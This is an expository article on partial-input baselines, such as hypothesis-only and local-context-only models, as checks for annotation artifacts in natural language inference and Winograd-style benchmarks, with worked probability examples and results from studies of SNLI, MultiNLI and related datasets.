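# Local-context-only and hypothesis-only baselines as checks on benchmark bias

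## What it means to test a benchmark with part of its input

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the pronoun "it" could refer to either object. Readers choose the trophy because they know that an object can be too large to fit into a container. Suppose a computer program sees only the end of the sentence, with each candidate substituted for the pronoun, as in "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large". Both fragments are plausible, and neither mentions that one object had to fit inside the other. If the program picked the right object well over half the time on thousands of fragments like these, it would be using something other than the situations described in the sentences.

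Researchers who build language-processing programs check their tests with partial-input baselines, which are models that receive only part of each test item. A baseline's score measures how well that part alone predicts the answer. The practice spread after 2018, when models given only one of the two sentences in an inference question scored far above chance on several large datasets.

### Benchmarks, labels and chance

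A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, on which researchers score and compare models. Each question is an item, and its correct answer is the label. Most benchmarks have a training set, from which a model learns, and a separate test set, on which it is scored. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) explain in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, this arrangement assumes that a model that reproduces the dataset's answers has solved the task the dataset is meant to represent. The assumption holds only if the dataset represents the task accurately, and people cannot confirm that by reading the items, because they read them one at a time. If a writer uses the same word whenever the instructions call for a false statement, the habit looks harmless in any single item, but over half a million items it becomes a pattern that learning algorithms are designed to find. An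 annotation artifact is an unintended pattern that comes from how people wrote or labelled the data and helps a model predict the label.

A partial-input score means little without a baseline, and "chance level" can refer to two different baselines. Random guessing gives 50% on questions with two options and 33% with three labels. Always giving the most common label scores higher if the labels are uneven, sometimes much higher. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that this method scores 65.1% on the trophy-and-suitcase questions in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that recasts them as true-or-false statements. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) examined ten datasets, and always giving the most common label scores 85.3% on the test set of one of them, so a model that scores 85%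 on that dataset may have learned nothing.

BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 used for many of the early results, were first trained on large quantities of ordinary text. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on labelled items, usually the benchmark's own training set. Zero-shot use means testing a model on a benchmark without training it on any of that benchmark's items, though it may have been fine-tuned on other data. For example, Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on an older set of 1,886 pronoun questions, tested it on their new benchmark, WinoGrande, and marked the result as zero-shot.

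### Inference questions and Winograd schemas

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Take the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". If the premise describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, the label is contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote that premise so that the ox carries the girl through the Sahara. The hypothesis stayed the same, but the label became entailment. Throughout an inference dataset, the hypothesis alone should not determine the label. A hypothesis-only baseline checks whether the label can be predicted from the hypothesis by giving a model the hypothesis without the premise.

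The trophy sentence is a different kind of example, called a Winograd schema. It has two candidate referents and a pronoun (in later versions a blank) that could grammatically refer to either, so a reader needs common sense to choose. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern published it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2012, with "big" instead of "large", as part of a proposed alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who had written of town councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councillors.

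Levesque and colleagues required that switch. Every schema has a special word and an alternate that replaces it. Both versions, called twin sentences, must make sense, and they must have different answers. With "large" the answer is the trophy, and with "small" it is the suitcase.

The requirement is meant to prevent shortcuts. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz point out in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that when a clause with a subject and an object precedes a pronoun, the pronoun more often refers to the subject. A program could use this tendency without understanding the situation. Twins remove the advantage because the subject is the right answer in one sentence and the wrong answer in the other. Levesque and colleagues also hoped that the design would make the test "Google-proof", meaning that statistics from a large body of text would help little. The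 local-context-only baseline, which Sakaguchi and colleagues ran on WinoGrande, tests that hope by giving the model a candidate and only the words close to the blank, much as in the trophy fragments above.

### The recipe

Feng and colleagues reduce the procedure to four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every item, in the training set and in the test set, down to that part.
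3. Train a new model on the cut training items.
4. Test that model on the cut test items.

The choice in step 1 is a guess about which part of the input might give away the answer. Researchers have kept the hypothesis and dropped the premise, kept the question and dropped the picture it is about, or kept the passage and dropped the question. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), groups these tests with ones that mask, drop or shuffle words.

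The other steps guard against misreading the score. The training items must be cut too, because a model trained on whole items might score poorly on cut ones only because they are unlike its training data. The test items must be separate from the training items because many fragments occur only once, so a lookup table would score perfectly on the training set and be useless on new items. The model must be new so that it has never been given the missing parts of the items. Feng and colleagues write of training "from scratch", but a baseline built on BERT has already been pretrained on ordinary text, so its score can reflect general associations between words as well as quirks of the dataset.

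### The accuracy ceiling

Write *z* for the part of the input that the model receives and *y* for the label. For any given *z*, some labels are more probable than others, and no method can do better than to pick the most probable one. It will then be right with probability max p(*y* | *z*). Averaging over all values of *z* gives the best accuracy attainable from that part:

$$A^{*} = \sum_{z} p(z)\,\max_{y}\, p(y \mid z)$$

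Statisticians call this best rule the Bayes classifier and its error rate the Bayes error. In *BOLT*, Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) write that error as 1 − ∫ max_*y* p(*y*) p(*z* | *y*) d*z*, where p(*y*) is the overall frequency of class *y* and p(*z* | *y*) is the density of input *z* within that class. This is the same quantity, because p(*z*) p(*y* | *z*) equals p(*y*) p(*z* | *y*).

For example, suppose the visible part of each item is one of two equally common phrases. The label is 1 for 80% of items with the first phrase and 50% of items with the second. The best rule answers label 1 for the first phrase and either label for the second, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. A larger model or a longer training run will not raise this 65% ceiling, because the phrases don't contain the missing information.

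Whether 65% is a high score depends on the baseline. It is 15 points above random guessing, but always answering label 1 also scores 65%, so the phrases add nothing. Suppose a third phrase, as common as each of the others, goes with label 2 in 80% of its items. The labels are then balanced, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, while the highest possible score from the phrases alone rises to (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3, or 70%. The phrases account for the 20-point difference.

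If *z* is empty, the formula gives the frequency of the most common label, and adding input can never lower the ceiling. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the importance of a group of features as the best performance with all features minus the best performance without that group, a difference that cannot be negative. The ceiling for a fragment therefore lies between the frequency of the most common label and the ceiling for the whole item, and benchmark makers want it near the lower end.

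Twin sentences are identical apart from one special word and have opposite answers. Any fragment that leaves out the special word therefore fits both answers equally often, so the best possible accuracy from it is exactly 50% as long as both twins stay in the dataset. This guarantee doesn't hold for fragments that include the special word. Levesque and colleagues warn about pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and its twin ending in "carcinogenic", where the last few words are enough to answer both.

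For a real benchmark, nobody knows p(*y* | *z*), so nobody can calculate the ceiling. The recipe instead gives the score of one trained model. No model can beat the ceiling on average, so that score estimates a lower bound on it. Because the test set is finite, the score can still exceed the ceiling by chance. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) supplies the exact class probabilities of its inputs and distinguishes accuracy computed from those probabilities, which cannot exceed the Bayes limit, from accuracy counted on one sampled outcome per input, which can. For a model guessing at random on WinoGrande's 1,767 test questions, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 51% or 52% is little evidence that a model does better than chance. On the 273 questions of the original Winograd collection, the standard error is about 3 points.

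A lower bound can show that the ceiling is high but not that it is low. If a hypothesis-only model scores 70% on a large test set with three balanced labels, the ceiling is at least about 70%, and the benchmark is, in Feng and colleagues' word, "cheatable". If the model scores 34%, the ceiling could still be high, because the model may have been too weak to find the pattern. In the three-phrase case, a model that never learned which phrase goes with which label scores about 50% under a ceiling of 70%. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) treats difficulty as relative to a family of models, so a fragment that was useless to the models of 2018 may be useful to later ones. The benchmark may also have a pattern in the withheld part, or in a combination of the two parts that neither part contains alone.

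### A cue, its use, and its legitimacy

People tend to draw several conclusions from a high partial-input score, and these need different evidence. The score shows that the data contain a cue but, as Schlegel and colleagues note, does not identify it. Researchers usually then look for the cue, for instance by calculating the share of each word's occurrences that carry a given label.

The baseline's success does not show that a particular model uses the cue. The baseline had to rely on it because it received only the fragment, whereas a model trained on whole items may have learned to combine the parts as intended. Williamson and colleagues make the same general distinction between a feature's predictive potential in the population and a particular algorithm's use of it. For NLI, Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score shows that a model might be ignoring the premise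 but cannot prove that it is. Finding out requires testing the model itself by changing the premise so that the label changes, as with the girl and the ox, and checking whether the model's answer changes too.

A score can't determine whether using the cue is illegitimate. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, that no single feature in a language-understanding task, such as the presence of one word, should carry any information about the label. In the formula, the ceiling for any one word should equal random guessing. They apply this even to the word "amazing" in film reviews. The word is associated with praise, but it can also appear under negation or in sarcasm, and a model that relies on it has learned how reviewers choose words rather than how to understand a review.

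In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that the rule is too broad because almost every feature correlates with the label. Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is an accident of who wrote the reviews. Telling the two correlations apart requires knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein argues that any useful definition of a spurious correlation must draw on that knowledge.

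Eisenstein's position seems more workable, but it is hard to apply to tests of common sense. Poliak and colleagues allow that a hypothesis-only model may be using background knowledge about the world, which could count as a legitimate part of understanding language, or statistical irregularities in the data, which could not. In the sentence about the pills, the statistical pattern matches a fact about the world. A program can learn by counting words that "pregnant" goes with women, and women do get pregnant while pills do not. Morgenstern and colleagues concede that this is a kind of commonsense knowledge, but they exclude the sentence because answering it takes only one shallow fact, and they wanted questions that make a system reason about several facts together.

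## Hypothesis-only baselines in natural language inference, 2018

### Sentences written to order

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs, and the people who wrote its hypotheses knew in advance which label each one had to have. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, recruited about 2,500 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

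This method produces balanced labels at low cost. To check quality, four more workers labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the data, and in 98% of those pairs at least three of the five labels agreed. But the workers judged one pair at a time, so relabelling can't reveal that thousands of false captions resemble one another.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to build MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and travel guides. The training set and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

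*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and three captions a crowd worker wrote for it. For the true caption (entailment), the worker counted the people and left out their sex: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the possible one (neutral), the worker added a motive: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The false one (contradiction) contains a "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." All three captions follow the instructions, but someone who saw only the last one would do well to guess that its label is contradiction, because adding a negation is an easy way to make a sentence false.

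### Classifiers that never see the premise

To measure how well such habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a text classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses and their labels alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results. The mismatched genres were absent from the training data, so the small difference between the two MultiNLI scores suggests that most of the cues come from how people write a true, possible or false sentence on request.

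Masatoshi Tsuchiya independently found the same thing in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (2018). Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, an older and simpler method that multiplies together the probabilities of the individual words under each label. It scored 63.3% when given only SNLI hypotheses. It scored 56.7% on SICK, a smaller inference dataset whose makers derived sentences from existing ones by rule instead of asking people to invent them. That is the same score as always answering "neutral", which the classifier did for nearly every item.

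### Finding the telltale words

Gururangan and colleagues then looked for the words that carried the information. For every word *w* and label *c* in the training set they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. Dividing both by p(*w*) gives log [p(*c* | *w*) / p(*c*)], so PMI compares how common a label is among sentences with the word with how common it is overall. A value of zero means that the label is equally common in both cases.

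Suppose the three labels are equally common and "sleeping" occurs 1,750 times, 1,470 of them in contradictions. Then p(*c* | *w*) is 0.84, the ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.333 = 2.52, and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is 0.92. A rare word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10. It ranks above "sleeping" although it helps with almost no items and the pattern may be due to chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count of a word with a label. "Sleeping" then has a share of 1,570 out of 2,050 and a PMI of 0.83, while the rare word has a share of 110 out of 310 and a PMI of 0.06.

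The words at the top of the resulting lists match the strategies in the bamboo example:

- Entailments contain general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and vague quantities such as "some" and "at least".
- Neutral hypotheses contain added detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") and reasons introduced by "because".
- Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". In SNLI they also contain "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

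Some of these habits may come from the instructions. Their example answers use "animals" and "outdoors", leave out the number of dogs, and add a purpose, "to catch a stick".

No single word accounts for much of the classifier's 67% accuracy. Of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in each dataset, the most common appears in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions and 7.6% of MultiNLI's. The classifier combines many weak cues, and sentence length is another. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, because unsupported details add length, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers apparently wrote true captions by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

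### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues also used the fastText classifier to divide each test set, labelling an item Easy if the classifier had got it right from the hypothesis alone and Hard otherwise. They then trained DAM, ESIM and DIIN, three of the strongest inference models of the time, on full premise-hypothesis pairs and scored them on each part.

| Model (accuracy, %) | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
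|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Every model scored at least 20 points lower on the Hard items than on the Easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most of the models' success comes from the Easy items and that the models rely heavily on annotation artifacts.

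Any decent model will get most of its correct answers on SNLI from Easy items, because they make up 67% of the test set. DIIN gets about 72% of its correct answers from them, only slightly more than their share. Hard items are those the hypothesis classifier gets wrong, but DIIN gets 72.7% of them right, far above the 33% expected from random guessing, so it must be using the premise. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy could arise because the models also used the cues and were misled when the cues pointed to the wrong label, or because Hard items are simply harder. The split can't separate these explanations.

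Tsuchiya made a similar split into easy and hard parts. Two neural networks trained on whole SNLI pairs scored 76.8% and 81.4%. When Tsuchiya replaced every word of each test premise with a symbol for an unknown word, their scores fell to 54.1% and 48.6%. That was still well above the 34.3% from always guessing the most common label, but only because of the easy part. On the hard part, both networks scored about 34%. So they had learned the cues in the hypotheses during training. As with any partial-input score, this doesn't show how much they relied on those cues when they could read the premise. In a similar test, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gives RoBERTa uninformative premises and finds it 23.3 points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it scores below random guessing.

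### Ten datasets

SNLI and MultiNLI were built by the same method, so testing only those two can't establish whether other methods produce less biased datasets. Poliak and colleagues divided their ten datasets into three groups. In the elicited datasets, people wrote hypotheses to fit given labels. In the judged datasets, the hypotheses came from rules, existing text or a program, and people only supplied the labels. The recast datasets were made by converting data from other language tasks into premise and hypothesis pairs, with little human involvement.

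The researchers modified InferSent, a neural network that normally turns each sentence into a vector and compares the two vectors. They removed the premise and trained the network to classify the hypothesis vector alone. The table lists the datasets by size.

| Dataset | Group | Labelled pairs | Commonest label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
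| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

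The hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, by almost 35 percentage points on SNLI. On SPR, its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that read both sentences.

The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, with at most 10,000 pairs each, while every larger dataset shows a gain. The neural network may therefore have had too few examples to learn any cues the small datasets contain. The evidence for an absence of hypothesis cues is strongest for SICK, where Tsuchiya's much simpler classifier also found none, though SICK could still contain other kinds of patterns. The evidence is weakest for DPR, whose pairs come from a collection of pronoun questions. For example, the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" goes with the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs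 are obedient". Because the hypothesis repeats nearly everything in the premise, a model should be able to do without the premise. But the best published system using both sentences scored only 49.5%, so no model could yet do the task, and the baseline's failure is uninformative.

The six gains have different causes. Like Gururangan and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues found words in SNLI that give away the label. All 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" that they counted were contradictions, and three of the ten most frequent contradiction words were forms of "sleep". FN+ has few such words. Its makers produced hypotheses by replacing one word in the premise, and when the new word was not a paraphrase, the result was often ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the model correctly labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with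 20% of those it correctly labeled not entailed. The model had apparently learned to label ungrammatical hypotheses "not entailed".

SPR is an awkward case because a model can judge some of its hypotheses from world knowledge alone. The hypotheses state that a participant in an event had some property, such as being aware or sentient. Without seeing the premise, the model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. Poliak and colleagues allow that using such knowledge may be legitimate, calling it "not strictly wrong" for language understanding, but they still want inference datasets to depend on both sentences. They cite an older definition by Oren Glickman, Ido Dagan and Moshe Koppel, under which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. By that definition, "Paris is the capital of France" is a poor test hypothesis,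 because a reader accepts it whatever the premise is.

This seems right for inference, where the task is to judge the relation between the sentences. A model can correctly learn that campaigns aren't sentient, but its score on SPR doesn't show that it can determine what follows from a given sentence. Poliak and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every new inference model with a version of itself that reads only the hypothesis. Researchers later disputed whether the same reasoning applies to commonsense tests.

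### Removing the cues

Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting the Easy items can create new cues. If a dataset's makers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Deletion also removes examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. Because the individual items are correct and the problem is their proportions, Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels.

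In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested how removing biased training data affects accuracy. They searched the training hypotheses for short phrases that tend to occur with one label. "Video games", for instance, occurs with the contradiction label 85.2% of the time. In one experiment they dropped every SNLI training item containing a phrase that occurred with a single label more than 70% of the time, which left 43.8% of the data. InferSent's accuracy on items whose phrases suggested the wrong label rose from 58.9% to 61.5%, while its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 84.5% to 80.9%. Training on a random sample of the same size gave 56.0% and 82.8%, so the filtering helped slightly with misleading items.

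Newer models narrowed the gap more than the filtering did. RoBERTa, trained on all of SNLI, scored 82.7% on Gururangan and colleagues' Hard items, 10 points above the best of their three models. It scored 75.8% on Liu and colleagues' stricter set of misleading items, compared with 98.9% on items whose phrases pointed to the right label.

Other researchers changed the instructions or the training. For *OCNLI* (2020), a Chinese inference dataset, each writer produced three hypotheses per label, in the hope that they would move past obvious ideas. The labels turned out to be easier to predict from the hypotheses alone than before. One variant allowed a negation in only one of the three contradictions and paid writers less for violations. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) instead changes the training, giving less weight to items that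 a hypothesis-only model can already answer. This lowered a measure of the main model's agreement with the bias from 49.85% to 45.00%, with almost no change in accuracy on SNLI.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models have since taken over much of the writing. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether they avoid the shortcuts of hurried workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and a third of SNLI's training premises. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises, so the models were not copying SNLI verbatim.

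Proebsting and Poliak then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 was therefore both the most accurate writer and the most predictable. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of its total. Any one of these would work as a false caption for a photo of hikers. Some of the words that give away the label, such as "There" and "couch", also occur in the instructions, and language models are known to copy words from their prompts.

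Many of the cues transfer from one writer to another. A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently follow the same strategies as the workers', but more consistently. A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored 65% on the human ones, and classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses and tested on another's scored between 68% and 81%. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that a Naive Bayes classifier using only the ten most informative words scores above 60% on each model's hypotheses. On the human hypotheses, it barely beats always guessing the most common label.

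These numbers probably overstate the problem for careful dataset makers. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did no filtering. They also requested captions for one premise at a time, so a model had no record of its earlier captions, even after it had put people in a pool thousands of times. SNLI's workers, by contrast, were warned against reusing sentences.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested better instructions with newer language models, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote hypotheses for premises taken from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. One prompt followed MultiNLI's instructions and included examples from it, and the other ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. A simple hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, 65.5% on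 the new items in MultiNLI's style and 41.9% on the items written to avoid cues. Instructions evidently matter a great deal. But the classifier had learned only MultiNLI's cues, so it could have missed new cues introduced by the second prompt, and 148 items are too few to train a classifier that could find them.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used the new items to test whether eight current language models benefit from the cues. They deleted all nouns from the items and measured how much of its accuracy above random guessing each model kept. All eight kept more on the items in MultiNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the items written to avoid cues (37% to 57%). When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more on the items written to avoid cues. The models can't have seen any of these items in training,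 so memorization doesn't explain the pattern. They still scored 93% to 98% on intact items without the cues, so they can evidently do the inference without them.

Large language models have also changed how people run the check, not always for the better. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two 27-billion-parameter models. Because these scores are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, it concludes that the dataset has no simple artifacts. F1 combines the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of that label's items it finds. If the score averages F1 over three balanced labels, a model that gives every item the same label gets only 16.7%, although its accuracy is 33.3%. Language models tend to give most items the same label when the input is damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found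 that one gave the same answer to at least 96% of MultiNLI items after the nouns were removed. A score below random guessing can thus mean that the model is no longer distinguishing the labels, and a classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses would be a much stronger test.

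## What success and failure of these baselines show, 2019 to 2023

Even if a classifier trained only on the hypotheses of *SEA-NLI* scored no better than random guessing, the dataset could still have a shortcut in its premises or in the combination of premise and hypothesis. In 2019, Feng and colleagues built two altered versions of SNLI to show how large such a shortcut can be.

### Labels in disguise

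For one version they copied every SNLI item three times, gave the copies the three different labels, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then occurs once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence all three times, so whichever label it picks, it gets one copy right and two wrong. Its accuracy is one third regardless of its size or training time. A model that reads the premise can get every item right by copying the label from it, without understanding the hypothesis.

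A premise-only baseline would expose this trick at once, because the premise is the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore also split the label between the two sentences. They put a code word (A, C or E) in front of each premise and another (B, D or F) in front of each hypothesis, and chose the pair to match the label:

| Premise code word | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis F |
|---|---|---|---|
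| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

If a model sees only the hypothesis and its code word is B, the premise could contain A, C or E, which would make the label entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the nine pairs are equally common, each label has a probability of one third. The same is true for D and F, since every column contains each label once. With three equally common code words, the accuracy ceiling for a hypothesis-only model is 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/3. Every row also contains each label once, so the ceiling for a premise-only model is one third too. A model that sees both code words can reach 100%, because each of the nine cells has only one label.

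The labels in the table follow a subtraction rule. If A, C and E are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and B, D and F are numbered the same way, the label depends on the hypothesis's number minus the premise's number, plus 3 if the result is negative. A result of 0 means entailment, 1 means neutral and 2 means contradiction. The label depends on both numbers, so neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone determines it.

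The one-third ceiling is exact only when the dataset consists solely of the nine code pairs, the most extreme version that Feng and colleagues describe. If the code words are added before real SNLI sentences, the hypotheses still contain words that hint at the label, such as "nobody" and "sleeping". A hypothesis-only model should then score about as well as it does on SNLI, while missing the code pairs that solve the whole dataset.

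Nobody puts code words into a real benchmark, and these constructions prove only that such a thing is possible. But they also show a general limit of partial-input testing. In an ideal inference dataset, neither sentence alone would reveal anything about the label, and the two together would determine it. The same is true of the code-word table, so partial-input baselines would give the same scores on both, and no set of them can distinguish a meaningless code from real inference.

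### One extra noun

Feng and colleagues then looked for a shortcut of this sort in the real SNLI. Their BERT-based classifier scored 88.28% with the premise and hypothesis, 70.10% with the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise.

The hypothesis-only model gets 29.9% of the test items wrong. Adding the noun raises accuracy by 4.5 points, which reduces errors by 15% (4.5 / 29.9). Adding the whole premise raises accuracy by 18.2 points, about four times as much. The 15% is a net figure, so if the model with the noun also got some items wrong that the hypothesis-only model got right, it must have solved more than 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model missed.

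A premise-only baseline would have done little to reveal this. SNLI's workers wrote one true, one possibly true and one false caption for each photo, so any premise, and any last noun, appears about equally often with each of the three labels. The noun helps predict the label only when combined with the hypothesis, as with the code words.

Feng and colleagues call this use of a noun an artifact because the noun looks useless to a human reader. One of their two examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise about a boy "smiling at the camera". The model answered entailment without the word "camera" and correctly answered contradiction with it. They retrieved the training items whose internal representations in BERT were closest to this example's. All three items listed mention a camera and have a hypothesis about a crying child, and in two of them the child in the premise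 is smiling. The model had apparently learned that children in front of cameras are not usually crying. But the correct label doesn't depend on the camera. If the boy were smiling at his mother, the hypothesis would still be false, and if he were crying at the camera, it would be true. Eisenstein counts a cue as legitimate if changing it changes the answer. By that standard "camera" is not legitimate, and its link to the label comes from what people happen to do in photographs.

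Their other example is less clear. The hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", the premise is "Little boy playing with his toy train", and the word "train" changes the model's prediction from contradiction to entailment. A train that a little boy plays with is a toy, and the item partly tests whether the model knows this. The clearest case against the general claim comes from SNLI's instructions, which pair "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true caption "There are animals outdoors". Changing the last noun, "field", to "kitchen" would make the caption false, so a model that infers "outdoors" from "field" is using the part of the premise that decides the answer.

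So one extra noun is not always an artifact. Feng and colleagues show two items and don't classify the rest, so the 4.5 points could come mostly from items like "camera" or mostly from items like "field". Their warning about baselines holds either way, because a model can answer about three quarters of SNLI correctly without seeing anything close to a whole premise, and the hypothesis-only score did not reveal the difference.

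They compare checking a dataset in this way to testing a scientific hypothesis, where a researcher guesses a particular shortcut and finds out whether it works. Nobody can guess every shortcut, and they remark that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task. They also mention SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset that its makers had filtered against partial-input models but that BERT then solved easily.

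Dataset makers still conclude that a dataset has no artifacts when a hypothesis-only model does poorly, an inference Feng and colleagues warned against. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that two language models did much worse without the premise, and concludes that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. Those models were trained on a different dataset, so they could not have learned cues specific to the new one. The drop in accuracy would prove little anyway, because Feng and colleagues' classifier lost 18 points on SNLI without the premise, and SNLI is the standard example of a dataset whose hypotheses give away their labels. The hypothesis-only score should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, because a comparison with the full model mostly shows that the premise is useful too.

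### Can ignore, or does ignore

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high partial-input score that every model trained on the dataset relies on shortcuts. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small pretrained model, ELECTRA-Small, scores 89.4% on whole SNLI items and 61.6% on hypotheses alone. The paper concludes that any performance between 33.3% and 61.6% probably relies on spurious correlations and not on inference. But the 61.6% score shows only that many items can be guessed from the hypothesis, not that a model given the premise as well is guessing. A careful person could answer those same items correctly by inference.

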